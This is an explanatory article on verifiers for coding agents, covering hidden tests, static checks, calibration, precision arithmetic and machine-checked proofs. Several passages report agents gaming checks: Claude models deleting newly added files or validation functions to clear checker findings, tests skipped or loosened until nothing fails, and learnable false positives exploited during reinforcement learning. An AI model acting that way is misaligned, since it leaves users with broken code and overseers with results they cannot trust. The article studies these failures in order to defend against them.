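# Verifiers for coding agents: structural checks, test runs and calibration

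## What a verifier does and the two ways it can be wrong

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to complete a software task, such as fixing a reported bug. It works inside a harness, the program that gives the model tools and instructions, runs checks and controls when it stops. The agent then submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A verifier is any procedure that passes, rejects or scores that patch. It can be a run of the project's tests, a second language model that reads the patch and assesses it, or a linter, which scans source code for suspicious patterns without running it.

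Agents write patches faster than people can review them, so automatic verifiers often decide which patches to accept. Every verifier makes mistakes, but these are manageable when their rate is known. It is harder to manage a verifier that accepts wrong code at a rate nobody has measured, which is common in work on coding agents.

### One bug, from issue to accepted patch

A user of SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, reported that creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 crashed the program whenever automatic evaluation was off. The error message read "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", though neither coordinate was imaginary. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes what happened when a coding agent called CodeStory tried to fix this bug.

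The agent received the user's report (called an "issue" on the code-hosting site GitHub) and a copy of the library from before the fix. The error came from a safety check, which calls a function `im()` to extract the imaginary part of each coordinate and raises the error if the result counts as true. CodeStory's patch made the check run only when evaluation is on, which stopped the crash. The patched library passed the benchmark's tests, and the grading program recorded the issue as solved.

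CodeStory's patch is wrong. The real fault was that, with evaluation off, `im()` returns something Python treats as true whatever the coordinate. SymPy's developers had fixed this by raising the error only when the imaginary part is definitely not zero. CodeStory's patch disables the check instead of fixing the fault, so a user can now create a point with an imaginary coordinate. Wang and colleagues showed the difference with one extra test, which tries to build the point (i, 1) with evaluation off. The developers' version correctly raises the error, while CodeStory's creates the point.

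### The two groups of tests

The grading tests in this story come from SWE-bench, a benchmark that underlies much of the research on verifying agents' patches. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files, then ran the tests before and after each fix. This filtering left 2,294 tasks. The SymPy bug belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that passed screening by professional developers (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

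Running the tests before and after the fix sorts them into two groups. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it checks whether the patch did what the issue asked for. Another SymPy bug gives a clean example: the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on exactly that input and checks the answer. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after, and it checks that the patch has not broken something that used to work. Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and 40% have two or more, while a median of 51 further tests guard existing behaviour. A patch must pass both groups. The agent does not see the tests that will grade it, which is why people call them hidden tests. (Some authors use other names for the two groups: Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, write of evaluation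 tests and regression tests.)

Fail-to-pass tests of this kind exist only after somebody has fixed the bug. An agent working on a new bug has the project's existing tests, which did not catch it, and no test for the fix unless someone writes one. *StatePortal* (2026) puts the success rate for writing one from the issue text alone at about a third of real issues or lower.

### False positives and false negatives

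CodeStory's patch is a false positive, a wrong patch that the verifier accepts. The opposite error, a false negative, is a correct patch that the verifier rejects. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one of its functions ignores an option called `copy`. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion that the agent cannot read. A patch that just makes the option work would fail.

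False negatives are harder to prove than false positives. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a single wrong patch that passes a test is enough to show the test is too weak. When a test rejects a patch, either the patch is wrong or the test is too strict, and somebody has to decide which by comparing the patch with an informally worded issue.

In static analysis, where tools examine code without running it and raise alarms about possible bugs, the terms are reversed. A "positive" is an alarm, so a false positive is an alarm about good code. *Evaluating Bug Finders*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, defines false positives as "reporting a weakness for correct code". *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) likewise classes 328 of 433 alarms at the Chinese company Tencent as false positives, meaning false alarms. For a verifier of patches, the positive outcome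 is acceptance, so a harness that rejected a correct patch because of a false alarm would produce a false negative.

Two rates describe a pass/fail verifier. The true positive rate is the share of correct patches it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong patches it accepts.

### Four uses of a verdict

The most obvious use of a verifier is as a gate that stops bad submissions from being accepted. A false positive lets faulty code into the project, where it causes problems for whoever later depends on it. A false negative sends the agent back to a patch that was already right, which wastes computing time and risks the agent breaking it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested gates that reject the agent's announcement that it has finished and tell it to continue. These gates raised the cost of a run to between 1.48 and 1.76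 times the baseline. They also raised average accuracy, though accuracy fell for some models.

A harness can also run the agent several times on one task and let the verifier choose which attempt to submit. Here a false negative often does no harm, because the pool may contain another correct attempt. A false positive may be submitted in place of a correct attempt. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, took 16 attempts per task from a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Picking an attempt at random solved 39.6% of tasks, and picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 65.6%. Their best verifier reached 54.2%, so its mistakes lowered the result by about eleven points.

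More attempts do not always help when a verifier accepts wrong patches. The tests for one Django issue used only text passwords, and Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found 25 patches that passed them but failed on any other kind of password. Another attempt with the same mistake would not help. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigns a penalty to each false positive and finds that the benefit of further attempts soon shrinks and can turn negative. The agent solves the easy tasks in its first few tries, and false positives are more likely on the hard tasks that remain.

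Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding it when an automatic check accepts its output, so a verifier's errors change the model itself. A false negative withholds reward from good work, while a false positive rewards bad work, and the model may learn to produce more of it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, and can stall or ruin training even when they are rare at the start.

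When a verifier scores a benchmark, its errors can mislead everyone who reads the scores. False positives raise scores and false negatives lower them. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out or to affect all agents equally, so rankings can change too. The top agent on SWE-bench Verified dropped to fifth place under the stronger tests that Yu and colleagues wrote.

A verifier that does well in one of these roles can fail in another. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two scoring models that were almost equally good at choosing among attempts, adding 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the models were used as a source of rewards, one supported steady improvement, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

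### What it means for a verifier to be calibrated

A verifier is calibrated when somebody has measured its true and false positive rates on patches like those it will check in use. If it gives scores, the scores must also match observed frequencies. For example, about nine in ten of the patches that score 0.9 should be correct.

An uncalibrated verifier need not be a bad one. It may be excellent, but nobody is in a position to know.

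A verifier's error rates should be measured on answers like those it will meet in use, because they can change when the model producing the answers changes. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which that model got stronger and the verifier's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83%, though the verifier itself stayed the same. Error rates that a team measured on last year's agent may therefore be a poor guide to how well the verifier will work on this year's.

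Shum and colleagues give the example of a verifier whose score of 0.9 is right only 60% of the time. Among patches a harness accepted at that score, four in ten would be wrong, rather than the one in ten the score implies. The same verifier might still rank attempts in the correct order, since ranking depends only on which score is higher, so a test of selection alone can miss the problem. Researchers therefore measure ranking (with a statistic called AUC) separately from how well scores match observed frequencies (with expected calibration error, or ECE).

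### The same verifier on two sets of patches

To judge how far to trust an accepted patch, a team needs to know the verifier's precision, the share of accepted patches that are correct. Precision depends not only on the verifier's error rates but also on how many of the incoming patches were correct. For example, a verifier with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 20% might receive 1,000 patches.

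| | 400 of 1,000 are correct | 100 of 1,000 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches accepted (95%) | 380 | 95 |
| Wrong patches accepted (20%) | 120 | 180 |
| All patches accepted | 500 | 275 |
| Precision | 76% | about 35% |

Nothing about the verifier differs between the columns. When few patches are correct, the wrong ones are so numerous that a fifth of them outweighs nearly all of the correct ones. With *p* for the share of incoming patches that are correct, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

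precision = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

In the right-hand column, reducing false positives improves precision more than catching every correct solution would. Raising the true positive rate to 100% lifts precision only to 36%, while halving the false positive rate to 10% lifts it to 51%. Precision also depends on the agent. If the agent were right four times in five, this same mediocre verifier would have a precision of 95%, mostly because so many of the agent's solutions would be correct.

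Precision also limits what a harness can gain by choosing among attempts. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that if the harness submits a random one of the accepted attempts at a task, more attempts raise its chance of success only up to the verifier's precision on that task. Suppose the attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of being correct, as in the right-hand column. Sixteen attempts will include at least one correct patch 81% of the time, but the submitted patch will be correct only about 34% of the time, and a thousand attempts would barely change that.

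A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong patches that it accepts. This is easy to confuse with the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which is often the only figure published. For example, Yu and colleagues found that stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches, or about one in five, which is a measure of precision. Calculating the false positive rate also requires counting the wrong patches that the original tests caught. We can do this roughly for the top agent in their comparison, which passed the original tests on 394 of 500 tasks and the stronger tests on 311. If we assume the stronger tests are correct, 189 of its attempts were wrong and the original tests accepted 83 of those, a false positive rate of 44%. The same 83 patches make up 21% of the agent's accepted patches.

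Now suppose the verifier is uncalibrated, and all that a team can see is that it accepted 500 patches out of 1,000. A perfect verifier that received 500 correct patches would produce that number. So would the verifier in the table with 400 correct patches, and so, near enough, would a coin toss with any number at all. With known error rates the team can work backwards:

*p* = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

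Here that gives (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 40% correct. Without the error rates, the count of 500 is almost no help in estimating how much of the code is right.

### Correct according to whom

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which patches are correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that research in this field distinguishes plausible patches from correct ones. A plausible patch passes a particular set of tests, while a correct patch does what the software is supposed to do across its whole range of use, only part of which any set of tests can sample. A correct patch also need not match the developers' own fix. In one study the paper cites, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developers' code.

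The label "correct" usually comes from hidden tests, so a new verifier's measured error rate is its rate of disagreement with an older one. Raghavendra and colleagues tested a verifier that scores patches against a written checklist, and it sometimes gave low scores to patches that passed the hidden tests. They had another language model, GPT-5, sort the failed checklist items in such cases on a sample of 100 tasks. It classed 54% of the items as substantive, typically because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. Measured against the tests, every low score for a passing patch counts as the checklist's mistake, even though some of those scores were probably right.

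Software maintainers also want things that tests do not cover. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who or what had written them. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of the human patches that had been merged years before. Some of their objections concerned style and project conventions, while others concerned code that did not fix the issue or broke something else. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to the review.

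If a maintainer rejects a patch over style after it passes the tests, whether the tests were wrong depends on whom the patch was for. The user who reported the crash may only want it fixed, while the maintainer has to keep working with the code. A team measuring its verifier has to decide whose judgement counts before labelling any patches.

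## Structural checks: what can be established without running the code

CodeStory's patch for the SymPy bug was valid Python, and the tests imported and ran it without trouble. A structural check, which examines the code or the change without running the program, would probably have found nothing wrong with it. Such checks accept some incorrect patches, but they are still worth having because most take little compute and some are almost never wrong when they reject a patch.

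| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Typical cost | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch applies | The change fits this version of the files | Everything about its content | Under a second | Block |
| Files parse | The text is valid code in its language | Whether the names in it exist, and what it does | Milliseconds per file | Block |
| Names resolve | The imports and functions the tool can trace exist | Names created at run time; whether it is the right function | Seconds | Block if the name is certainly missing |
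| Linter | None of the listed patterns occurs | Any fault without a rule | Seconds | Warn, except on definite errors |
| Type checker | Values fit their declared or inferred types | A wrong value of the right type | Seconds to minutes | Block in fully typed code, otherwise warn |
| Build | The compiler accepts the whole project | Behaviour | Seconds to an hour | Block |
| Security and data-flow analysis | The tool found no dangerous pattern it has a rule for | Other flaws, and those its rules miss | Minutes or more | Mostly warn |
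| Rules about the change | No protected file is gone and required files exist | Whether the remaining code still does its job | Under a second | Block, with a way to ask for an exception |
| Machine-checked proof | The code meets its specification on every allowed input | Whether the specification is what people meant | Minutes to hours, plus writing the specification | Block, if people have agreed the specification |

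A check should block a patch when failing it proves that the patch is broken. Code that does not parse cannot be right, so a gate on parsing rejects practically no correct patches. A check that often flags correct patches should only warn.

In either case, the harness should count only the problems that the patch introduced. Wynter (2026) had to do this in *Fixed or Deleted?*, a study of how agents repair violations of project rules, because four of the pull requests did not compile before the agent started work.

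### Parsing, and SWE-agent's edit check

In 2024, agents had trouble writing code that parses. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) presented a harness with a command that replaced a range of lines in a file and ran a linter on the result. If an edit introduced a serious error, such as wrong indentation or an extra bracket, the harness discarded the edit and showed the agent the error message, with the code before and after the change. The agent then had to try again.

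An agent using GPT-4 Turbo was tested on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. It solved 18.0% of them when its editing command included a linter, 15.0% when the command had no linter, and 10.3% with no editing command. The three-point difference between the first two results is only nine tasks, so chance could explain much of it.

Agents still got stuck on bad edits even when those edits were refused. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of runs contained at least one failed edit. Agents attempting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure. Some of that drop is a selection effect, because edits that fail once tend to be harder. A language model classified the unsuccessful runs on the smaller subset by cause and attributed 23.4% of them to a series of failed edits.

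Later harnesses have moved this check or dropped it. The SWE-bench team now compares models using mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a bash shell and no special tools, so nothing inspects the model's edits. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 384 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks this way, according to the results by task length in *openJiuwen* (2026). It evidently did well without an edit check, but nobody compared its results with and without one.

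*openJiuwen* describes a harness that warns the agent about problems after an edit but leaves the edit in place. A language server (the program that supplies a code editor with its error markers) lists the problems. The harness ranks them, removes duplicates, caps the number per file and in total, and adds those that remain to what the model reads next. With Claude Opus 4.5, the harness solved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified. The paper reports no run with this feedback switched off, so the feedback's contribution to that score is unknown. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that agents with a free choice of tools search the text with `grep` and rarely query a language server, which is a reason to deliver the warnings automatically.

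### Names, types and lint

Language models sometimes call library functions that do not exist, and a tool can find these mistakes by looking up the name. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) examined six models' answers to Python tasks that need libraries. Between 8.1% and 40% of the answers used an invented feature. Static tools, including the type checkers mypy and Pyright, found 14–85% of these inventions and 16–70% of all errors, depending on the model and the task set. After reading the faulty code by hand, the researchers estimated that static methods could catch at most 48.5–77% of the errors.

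False alarms varied just as much. On Claude 3's answers to one set of data-science tasks, Pyright found 70% of the faulty programs, and 61% of the programs it flagged were faulty. On a broader set of tasks, it found only 20% of the faulty programs, and only about a third of those it flagged were faulty. Claude 3 is several generations old, but a tool's error rates can change this much when only the tasks differ.

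Another difficulty with linters is that an agent can break a working program while clearing their alerts. *LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran linters on 13,061 working programs from programming contests. The linters raised 171,662 alerts, of which 67% concerned style and about 11% concerned error-prone code. The study then asked models to clear the alerts without changing what the programs did. After GPT-5.4-mini's edits, only 68.3% of the programs still worked, and in those it had removed 90.4% of the alerts. Even the standard automatic fixing tools, which use no language model, broke about a quarter of the programs.

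The models had one attempt and could not run the tests, so an agent in a good harness would notice some of the damage. Still, requiring zero lint alerts forces the agent to rewrite correct code, mostly for style. It makes more sense to block only on the few rules that indicate a definite fault, such as an undefined name, and report the rest as warnings.

### Building the project

In a compiled language, a build checks names and types across the whole project, and can catch errors that other checks miss. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects, then had Claude models repair them on machines with no compiler. Most of the defects broke a project-specific rule, such as one that code in the data layer must not import from the web layer. A scoring program that read the final code accepted 851 repairs, including some from a comparison with GitHub's review tool.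 When Wynter built them, 50 failed to compile, all in Rust or C++.

She also ran nine free static tools on the defects before any repair. Together they found 8 of the 31 defects and flagged none of the lines changed in five correct pull requests. The Rust build, run with the linter Clippy, found the most defects, six of the ten in Rust. Three of those were forbidden dependencies between packages, which the build rejected because they created a cycle. Two C++ analysers found none of the twelve C++ defects.

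The count is low mostly because general-purpose tools don't come with a particular project's layering rules. CodeAssure, a commercial checker, flagged all 31 defects, though in seven cases it reported only part of the problem. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and the tool had been set up with the types of rule that the defects broke. The result is good evidence for writing a project's rules in a form that a tool can check, but it is poor evidence that CodeAssure analyses code better than the free tools do.

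### Security and data-flow analysis

Data-flow analysis traces values through a program. For example, it flags code where text from a web request can reach a database query without being sanitized. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used security tools, check code against rules that describe such patterns.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human judgement on 1,080 programs by GPT-4o. Reviewers checked each program for the one weakness its task was designed to provoke, and judged 39% of the programs vulnerable. CodeQL missed 66% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep missed 46%. The published precision and recall imply that CodeQL raised false alarms on about 11% of the secure programs and Semgrep on about 31%.

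A harness that used CodeQL as a gate here would have accepted 80% of the programs, and about 68% of those would have been secure. Since 61% of all the programs were secure, a clean report would have raised the probability that a program was secure by only about 7 percentage points.

Rules written for the flaw in question seem to do better. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 41 CodeQL rules, twelve of them specific to its test scenarios. When the researchers inspected a small sample of 40 AI-written outputs by hand, half of them flagged, they counted one false alarm and two misses. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports results for Semgrep on a larger sample, though of training data for code generators rather than agents' patches. Semgrep flagged 91 of 1,200 clean samples and, in another run, missed 91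 of 240 samples that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable.

A gate that blocked on every finding would be unusable in many projects. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a CodeQL scan of 7,696 GitHub files that their developers credited to AI tools. The scan produced at least one finding in 46.4% of the files, including trivial ones such as unused variables.

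GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, runs the project's tests and linter, then CodeQL and other security tools, and tries to fix what they report before it asks a person for review. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) explains that administrators can switch off individual tools, for instance where CodeQL takes too long. Some of the checks are simple lookups. For example, GitHub compares each new dependency with a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities. A match with known malware is reason enough to block the change, whatever a team decides about CodeQL's alerts.

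### Rules about the change itself

An agent can clear an alarm by deleting the code that caused it. Deleting a new feature removes any defect in it, and the remaining code may still parse, build and pass every scan. To catch this, a harness must check the change as well as the resulting code.

Claude Fable 5.1, the largest model in Wynter's experiment, deleted or emptied a newly added file, or undid a rename, in 44 of its 125 runs without the checker. She then gave the models CodeAssure's findings, with and without a rule that reports deleted files.

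| Model | Runs that removed the feature, rule off | Rule on | Successful repairs, rule off | Rule on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 | 54% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 | 70% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 | 85% | 93% |

A repair counts as successful here if it compiles and keeps the feature. The gain for Fable is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two gains are statistically significant. The rule itself costs almost nothing to run, but it raised the total cost per change by 13–42% because agents that could no longer delete the file had to make the repair.

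The rule also missed 21 Python repairs, across all versions of the experiment, in which the agent left the file in place but deleted the validation function inside it. Tests raise the same problem. A deleted test file is easy to spot, but an agent can also mark a test as skipped or loosen its condition until nothing fails. A harness can count test functions, conditions and skip markers before and after the change. A lower count is sometimes legitimate, as when a developer merges two tests, so it is better to send such a patch to a person than to reject it. For tests that nobody should change, the harness can restore the original files before running them.

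Checking that a required output exists takes just as little compute. Some of Wynter's projects require a test with every new command, and in ten runs the agent never wrote one despite the checker's findings. Looking for the file would show whether a test had been added, but an empty test would pass. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) explains that OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, therefore instructs a model to reject tests that exercise only stand-ins for the real code. If the output is a data file, the harness can also confirm that it parses and has the right fields, but not that the values are right.

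A checker that reports only some of the errors can be worse than no checker. One of Wynter's pull requests left four calls to a function without a newly required argument, and the checker reported only one of them. In four out of five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed that call and stopped. Without the checker, it had fixed the whole problem every time. The harness should therefore tell the agent that a list of findings may be incomplete.

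### A wrong answer that passes every check so far

Suppose an issue asks for a function that works out how many pages a website needs to display a list of items. The agent submits this:

```python
def pages_needed(items: int, per_page: int) -> int:
    """Return the number of pages needed to show all items."""
    return items // per_page + 1
```

The patch applies and the file parses. Every name resolves, the function takes and returns integers as declared, and a linter reports no problems. No untrusted text reaches a dangerous operation. The change deletes nothing, and a function with the required name exists.

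With 25 items and 10 per page, `//` divides and rounds down to 2, and the function correctly returns 3. With 20 items it also returns 3 when it should return 2, so the website shows an empty last page. The type checker cannot catch this bug, because 2 and 3 are both integers. A test with 25 items would miss it too.

### Machine-checked proof

To rule out such errors without running the code, someone has to state what the right answer is. A formal specification does this in mathematical language, and a proof checker can then confirm that the code satisfies it for every allowed input. For *n* items, *p* per page and a result of *r* pages, where *n* is at least zero and *p* at least one, the specification needs two conditions:

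*r* × *p* ≥ *n*

(*r* − 1) × *p* < *n*

The first condition requires enough pages for all the items, and the second requires that one page fewer would not be enough. The agent's function violates the second condition when *n* is 20 and *p* is 10, because 2 × 10 is not less than 20. The function therefore can't be proved to meet both conditions, so the gate rejects the patch.

But if the specification had contained only the first condition, the function could be proved to meet it and the website would still show an empty page. The function returns *q* + 1, where *q* is *n*/*p* rounded down, and (*q* + 1) × *p* is always greater than *n*.

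*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of checking to real software, with specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of certain histograms. The specification requires every point of the shape to lie inside the plot's bounds and each of the four sides to touch a point.

The researchers modelled only the code that the fix changes, because proving things about the whole library would be infeasible. For each unchanged function that this code calls, they wrote an axiom, a statement about the function's behaviour that is assumed without proof. In the Matplotlib task, an axiom states that a certain function returns all the points when set to keep them all. The researchers tested axioms by running the real functions on many inputs. They also required the repaired code to verify against the specification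 and the original buggy code to fail.

The proof covers a model of the fix written in a verification language, while the project runs ordinary Python. Tests and language-model auditors check that the model matches the Python code, but there is no proof that it does. Ma and colleagues accept that their guarantee depends on this match and on the axioms.

Working unaided, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the same tasks. For each passing patch, an auditing model then looked for a new test that the developers' fix passed and the agent's patch failed. It found one for nearly a third of the passing patches, which lowered the pass rate to 58.2% of tasks. Some of the rejected patches may have differed from the developers' fix in ways that no user would mind.

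When the agent received the correct specification, it passed the hidden tests on about 95% of tasks. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the pass rate to 88.2%. Nearly all the patches that passed the tests also passed verification. But the researchers prepared these specifications with access to the developers' fix and the hidden tests, which don't exist for a new bug.

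An agent facing a new bug has to write the specification itself. When agents did this, their results did not improve, and they passed the tests on 83.8% to 85.6% of tasks, depending on the verification system. In a separate experiment, the model wrote specifications from the issue and the repository alone, and a panel of auditing models approved only 56% of them. Few had the flaw in the page-count example, where a condition is too weak to exclude a buggy function. Far more of them, 42.5%, left out part of the task. If a fix involves three functions, for example, a flawless specification of two of them still allows the third to do anything.

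Agents did no better in VeriBench, which asks them to translate Python programs into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and to state and prove theorems about the programs. In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues report that every file from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code passed Lean's type checker. Lean accepts a file with unfinished proofs if the gaps are marked, so the benchmark scores completed proofs separately. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how much of a human-reviewed set of theorems the agent's theorems cover. Codex and Claude Code scored at most 0.105 on this measure. A language model estimated the coverage, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of human experts, so the exact figure is uncertain.

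If a gate accepts any valid proof, its false positive rate depends on who wrote the specification. Ma and colleagues audited specifications that an agent had written while fixing bugs, and found defects in 92% of those from failed attempts and about half of those from attempts that passed the hidden tests. When the agent writes both the code and the specification, a proof is weak evidence that the code resolves the issue until someone else has compared the specification with the issue.

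## Running tests: which tests, who writes them and what a pass proves

Few projects have a formal specification, so most teams rely on tests instead of proofs. A test runs the code on particular inputs and compares the output with the expected results, using assertions such as `assert pages_needed(20, 10) == 2`. If the two values differ, the assertion raises an error and the test fails.

A patch that passes its tests has satisfied their assertions on the inputs they use. How likely it is to be right on other inputs depends on who chose the tests and how well they chose them. The coding agent that wrote the patch often wrote the tests too.

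### From a clean environment to a repeated run

Suppose a project has merged the faulty page-count function, `items // per_page + 1`, and a user reports that a list of 20 items ends with an empty page. An agent submits a fix, and the harness has to test it.

The harness first builds a clean environment with a fresh copy of the repository and the package versions the project expects. The agent's own workspace is unsuitable because it may contain packages and files that aren't in the patch. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites studies in which network access, computing resources and package versions also affected tests and builds. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, deal with this by freezing all packages in an offline image and running the grading tests in a separate container. They release a task only if the developers' own patches pass every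 test in that image.

Next, the harness runs the project's existing tests on the old code. Some may already fail, and those failures should not count against the patch. The tests that pass serve as regression tests, like the pass-to-pass tests of SWE-bench. If one of them fails once the patch is applied, that normally counts against the patch, but an old test can enforce behaviour that must change to resolve the issue. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), which audits the training set SWE-Gym, found such tests in three tasks.

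Someone must also write a reproduction test that fails on the old code for the reason the user reported. In this example, the assertion about 20 items is enough, because the old function returns 3. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) notes that agents with a fixed workflow often have a step for reproducing the bug, while agents that plan their own work may write a patch without trying to.

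The harness then applies the patch and runs both groups of tests. The reproduction test can turn out in four ways:

| Without the patch | With the patch | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The patch changed the behaviour that the test checks |
| Fails | Fails | The patch did not fix the bug, or the test is wrong |
| Passes | Passes | The test never reproduced the bug |
| Passes | Fails | The test did not reproduce the bug, and the patch may have broken something |

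Running a test only on the patched code doesn't show whether it would also pass without the patch. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran each of the agent's reproduction tests with the patch and again with the patch reverted. Their harness gave no credit when a test passed both times, and it stopped searching once a test failed without the patch and passed with it. It solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts per task, and took about half as many steps. Without the run on the reverted code, the success rate fell to 47.4%.

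Finally, the harness repeats the runs to find flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same version of the code. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often lacks the information needed to tell whether it is flaky. Three detectors that read only the code had scored well largely because of shortcuts in the data used to evaluate them. Rerunning the tests is more reliable but can take many runs. A test that fails at random in 10% of runs has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

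Even rare random failures can make correct patches fail a large test suite. If each of the 51 regression tests in a median SWE-bench task failed independently once in a hundred runs, about 40% of correct patches would fail at least one. A harness can rerun a failing test with and without the patch, and if it fails about equally often in both cases, the failure isn't evidence against the patch. But if the test became flaky only after the patch, the patch may have introduced a timing fault, and rerunning the test until it passes would hide that fault.

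Agents' tests seem more likely to be flaky than people's. A static analysis in *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as human ones, mainly because of random values and careless use of files. The flags are based on patterns in the code, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

### Why wrong code passes

The simplest reason is that the tests try too few inputs. The faulty page-count function passes every test in which the last page is only partly full.

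*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) gives a well-known example of incorrect code passing its tests. The example comes from HumanEval, an early benchmark of 164 short Python problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. One problem asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a data type that does not keep its contents in order, but it still passed all of HumanEval's tests for the problem.

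EvalPlus used ChatGPT to generate difficult inputs, then altered them automatically, for instance by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. It discarded inputs that the problem did not allow and took the expected answers from the benchmark's reference solutions. The average number of tests per problem rose to 764.1. Across 26 models, the largest drop in scores was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. Two open models that had not outranked ChatGPT before now did. Some of the reference solutions also turned out to be wrong.

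Most of the extra tests were redundant. A subset averaging 16.1 tests per problem, chosen for the faults it could detect and the code it ran, was almost as effective as the full set. But EvalPlus could identify that subset only because it had a reference solution and many wrong answers to try the tests on, which a team fixing a new bug doesn't have.

A test can also run the faulty code without checking its output. The line `pages_needed(20, 10)`, with no assertion, passes unless the function crashes. Mohsin and colleagues examined tests written by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and found that the median test contained no assertions.

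More assertions do not help if the agent has misunderstood the task. An agent that wrongly thinks 20 items need three pages will write code that returns 3 and a test that expects 3. *ExecCritic* (2026) points out that asking the same agent for more tests may not solve this, because "the same blind spot can shape both the solution and the evidence". In its harness, a separate agent writes the tests without seeing the patch, and the repairing agent can change the code but not the tests. This prevents the tests from copying the patch, though two agents can still misread a vague issue in the same way, especially if they use the same model.

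Inputs that expose a bug are also hard to find. Salesforce asked 12 models to write such inputs for faulty programs. On average, 86.4% of the inputs were valid, but only 61.3% triggered the fault.

### What a pass on the agent's own tests is worth

Cuadron and Gupta measured how well agents' own tests predict whether their work is correct. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench (November 2026), consists of 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by its earlier work. Hidden tests grade its work on every request, but the agent is never shown the results.

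In BOBA-Bench, agents that started from correct code completed about 95% of single requests, but their final code passed every hidden test in only 51% of chains of requests. Much of this gap arises because the chance of failure compounds over a chain. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 independent requests would complete all of them only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents completed 39% of the chains without a failure at any point, and in another 12% they broke something and later repaired it.

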